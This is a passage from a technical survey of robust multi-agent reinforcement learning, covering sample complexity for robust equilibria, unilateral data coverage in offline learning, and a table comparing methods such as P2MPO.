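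The regret over $T$ rounds is of order $dH^2\max_iA_i\sqrt T$, but each round uses about $nHT^2$ trajectories, because the algorithm runs $T$ updates for each of $n$ agents and $H$ stages and draws about $T$ trajectories per update. Since an $\varepsilon$-robust CCE takes about $H^4d^2\max_iA_i^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the total number of trajectories grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$. Comparing this regret with the $\sqrt K$ of Farhat and colleagues, where $K$ counts single episodes, is therefore misleading. The result does show that a learner can avoid the joint-action factor even when it cannot enumerate the states.

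### Recorded data

For a single agent, it can be enough for recorded data to cover a good policy. In a game, the data must also cover what happens when one agent deviates from a candidate equilibrium, because otherwise we can't tell whether it is an equilibrium. In the game with risky and safe actions, both agents playing risky succeeds with probability 0.8, but data on that pair alone do not show what happens to an agent that plays safe while the other plays risky. If that agent succeeded half the time, it would earn $0.5+0.5=1$, so it would deviate.

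This requirement, called unilateral coverage, is that the records cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns corrupted data rather than uncertain transitions, cites earlier proofs that unilateral coverage is necessary and sufficient in zero-sum and general-sum games. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) states that it is necessary only in the worst case. A deviation needs no coverage if it is unprofitable even under the most favourable estimate consistent with the data. In the A/B/D game, for instance, two agents that both play A earn the maximum of 1, so records of (A,A) alone show that neither agent can gain by deviating.

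Covering an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent takes far fewer joint actions than covering all of them. For ten agents with five actions each and a deterministic equilibrium, it takes 41 of the 9,765,625 joint actions in each state. A coefficient $C$ measures how well the recorded data cover these joint actions. It is the largest ratio between the probability that the equilibrium, or a deviation from it, reaches a state and joint action and the frequency of that combination in the data. If the data are spread evenly over all joint actions, $C$ is at least $\prod_i A_i$ for a deterministic equilibrium, so it again grows with the number of joint actions.

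In a robust game, the records must cover the states that these policies reach under every model in the uncertainty set. In the three-stage game, they would have to include visits to the bad state. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Jose Blanchet and co-workers, calls this condition robust unilateral coverage and shows that it is enough to learn a robust Nash equilibrium. The method, P2MPO, is pessimistic both about the nominal model, which the records leave uncertain, and about how the real environment differs from it. In live play, optimism makes agents try what they do not know, but a learner with fixed records cannot try anything, so it does better to avoid what it does not know.

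According to Farhat and colleagues, P2MPO needs on the order of $C H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples for TV sets, though Zheng and Lin quote the bound differently, as do Gai and Shi. Farhat and colleagues also report a 2025 bound by Na Li and co-workers in which $\sum_iA_i$ replaces the product and $S$ replaces $S^2$. Farhat and colleagues attribute the improvement to the coverage coefficient and note that the bound would again depend on the product if the recorded data were evenly spread.

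Both methods mainly aim at robust Nash equilibria. For a robust CCE, the records would have to cover every joint action that the device draws and every joint action that results when one agent changes its own part of a draw. In the A/B/D game, a policy that always plays (A,A) needs records of five of the nine joint actions. A device that draws (A,A) or (B,B) needs eight, all except (D,D). A robust CE needs the same coverage, because an agent that changes its action after a recommendation also changes only its own part. A CCE might be easier to learn from records than a particular Nash equilibrium, because a learner that may choose among many CCEs could look for one that its records happen to cover.

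### The methods side by side

All of these methods assume that the game has a last stage. In 2026, Zachary Roch and Yue Wang studied robust games that have no last stage and in which the agents care about their long-run average reward.

The table compares the methods in this section. The action column shows how the number of samples, episodes or rounds depends on the agents' action counts. $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the recorded data.

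| Method | Access to data | Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Dependence on actions | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | live play and an estimator of the worst case | general, but small | CE | $\max_iA_i^2$ | $D\le\varepsilon/(SH^2)$, or $D<p_{\min}/H$ |
| Farhat and colleagues, TV | live play | joint-action TV | Nash, CE, CCE | $\prod_iA_i$ | fail states |
| Farhat and colleagues, KL | live play | joint-action KL | Nash, CE, CCE | $\prod_iA_i$ | no very rare transitions |
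| Zheng and Lin | live play | TV around each of $d$ factors | CCE | through $d$, up to $S\prod_iA_i$ | linear model, minimum value 0, exploratory features |
| Gai and Shi, simulator | simulator | fictitious TV | CCE | through $d$, up to $S\max_iA_i$ | linear model for each agent |
| Gai and Shi, live | nominal and worst-case environments | fictitious TV | CCE | $\max_iA_i^2$, and through $d$ | linear model for each agent, worst case on request |
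| P2MPO | records | joint-action TV or KL | Nash | $C\prod_iA_i$ | robust unilateral coverage |
| Na Li and co-workers | records | TV | mainly Nash | $C\sum_iA_i$ | coverage of deviations |
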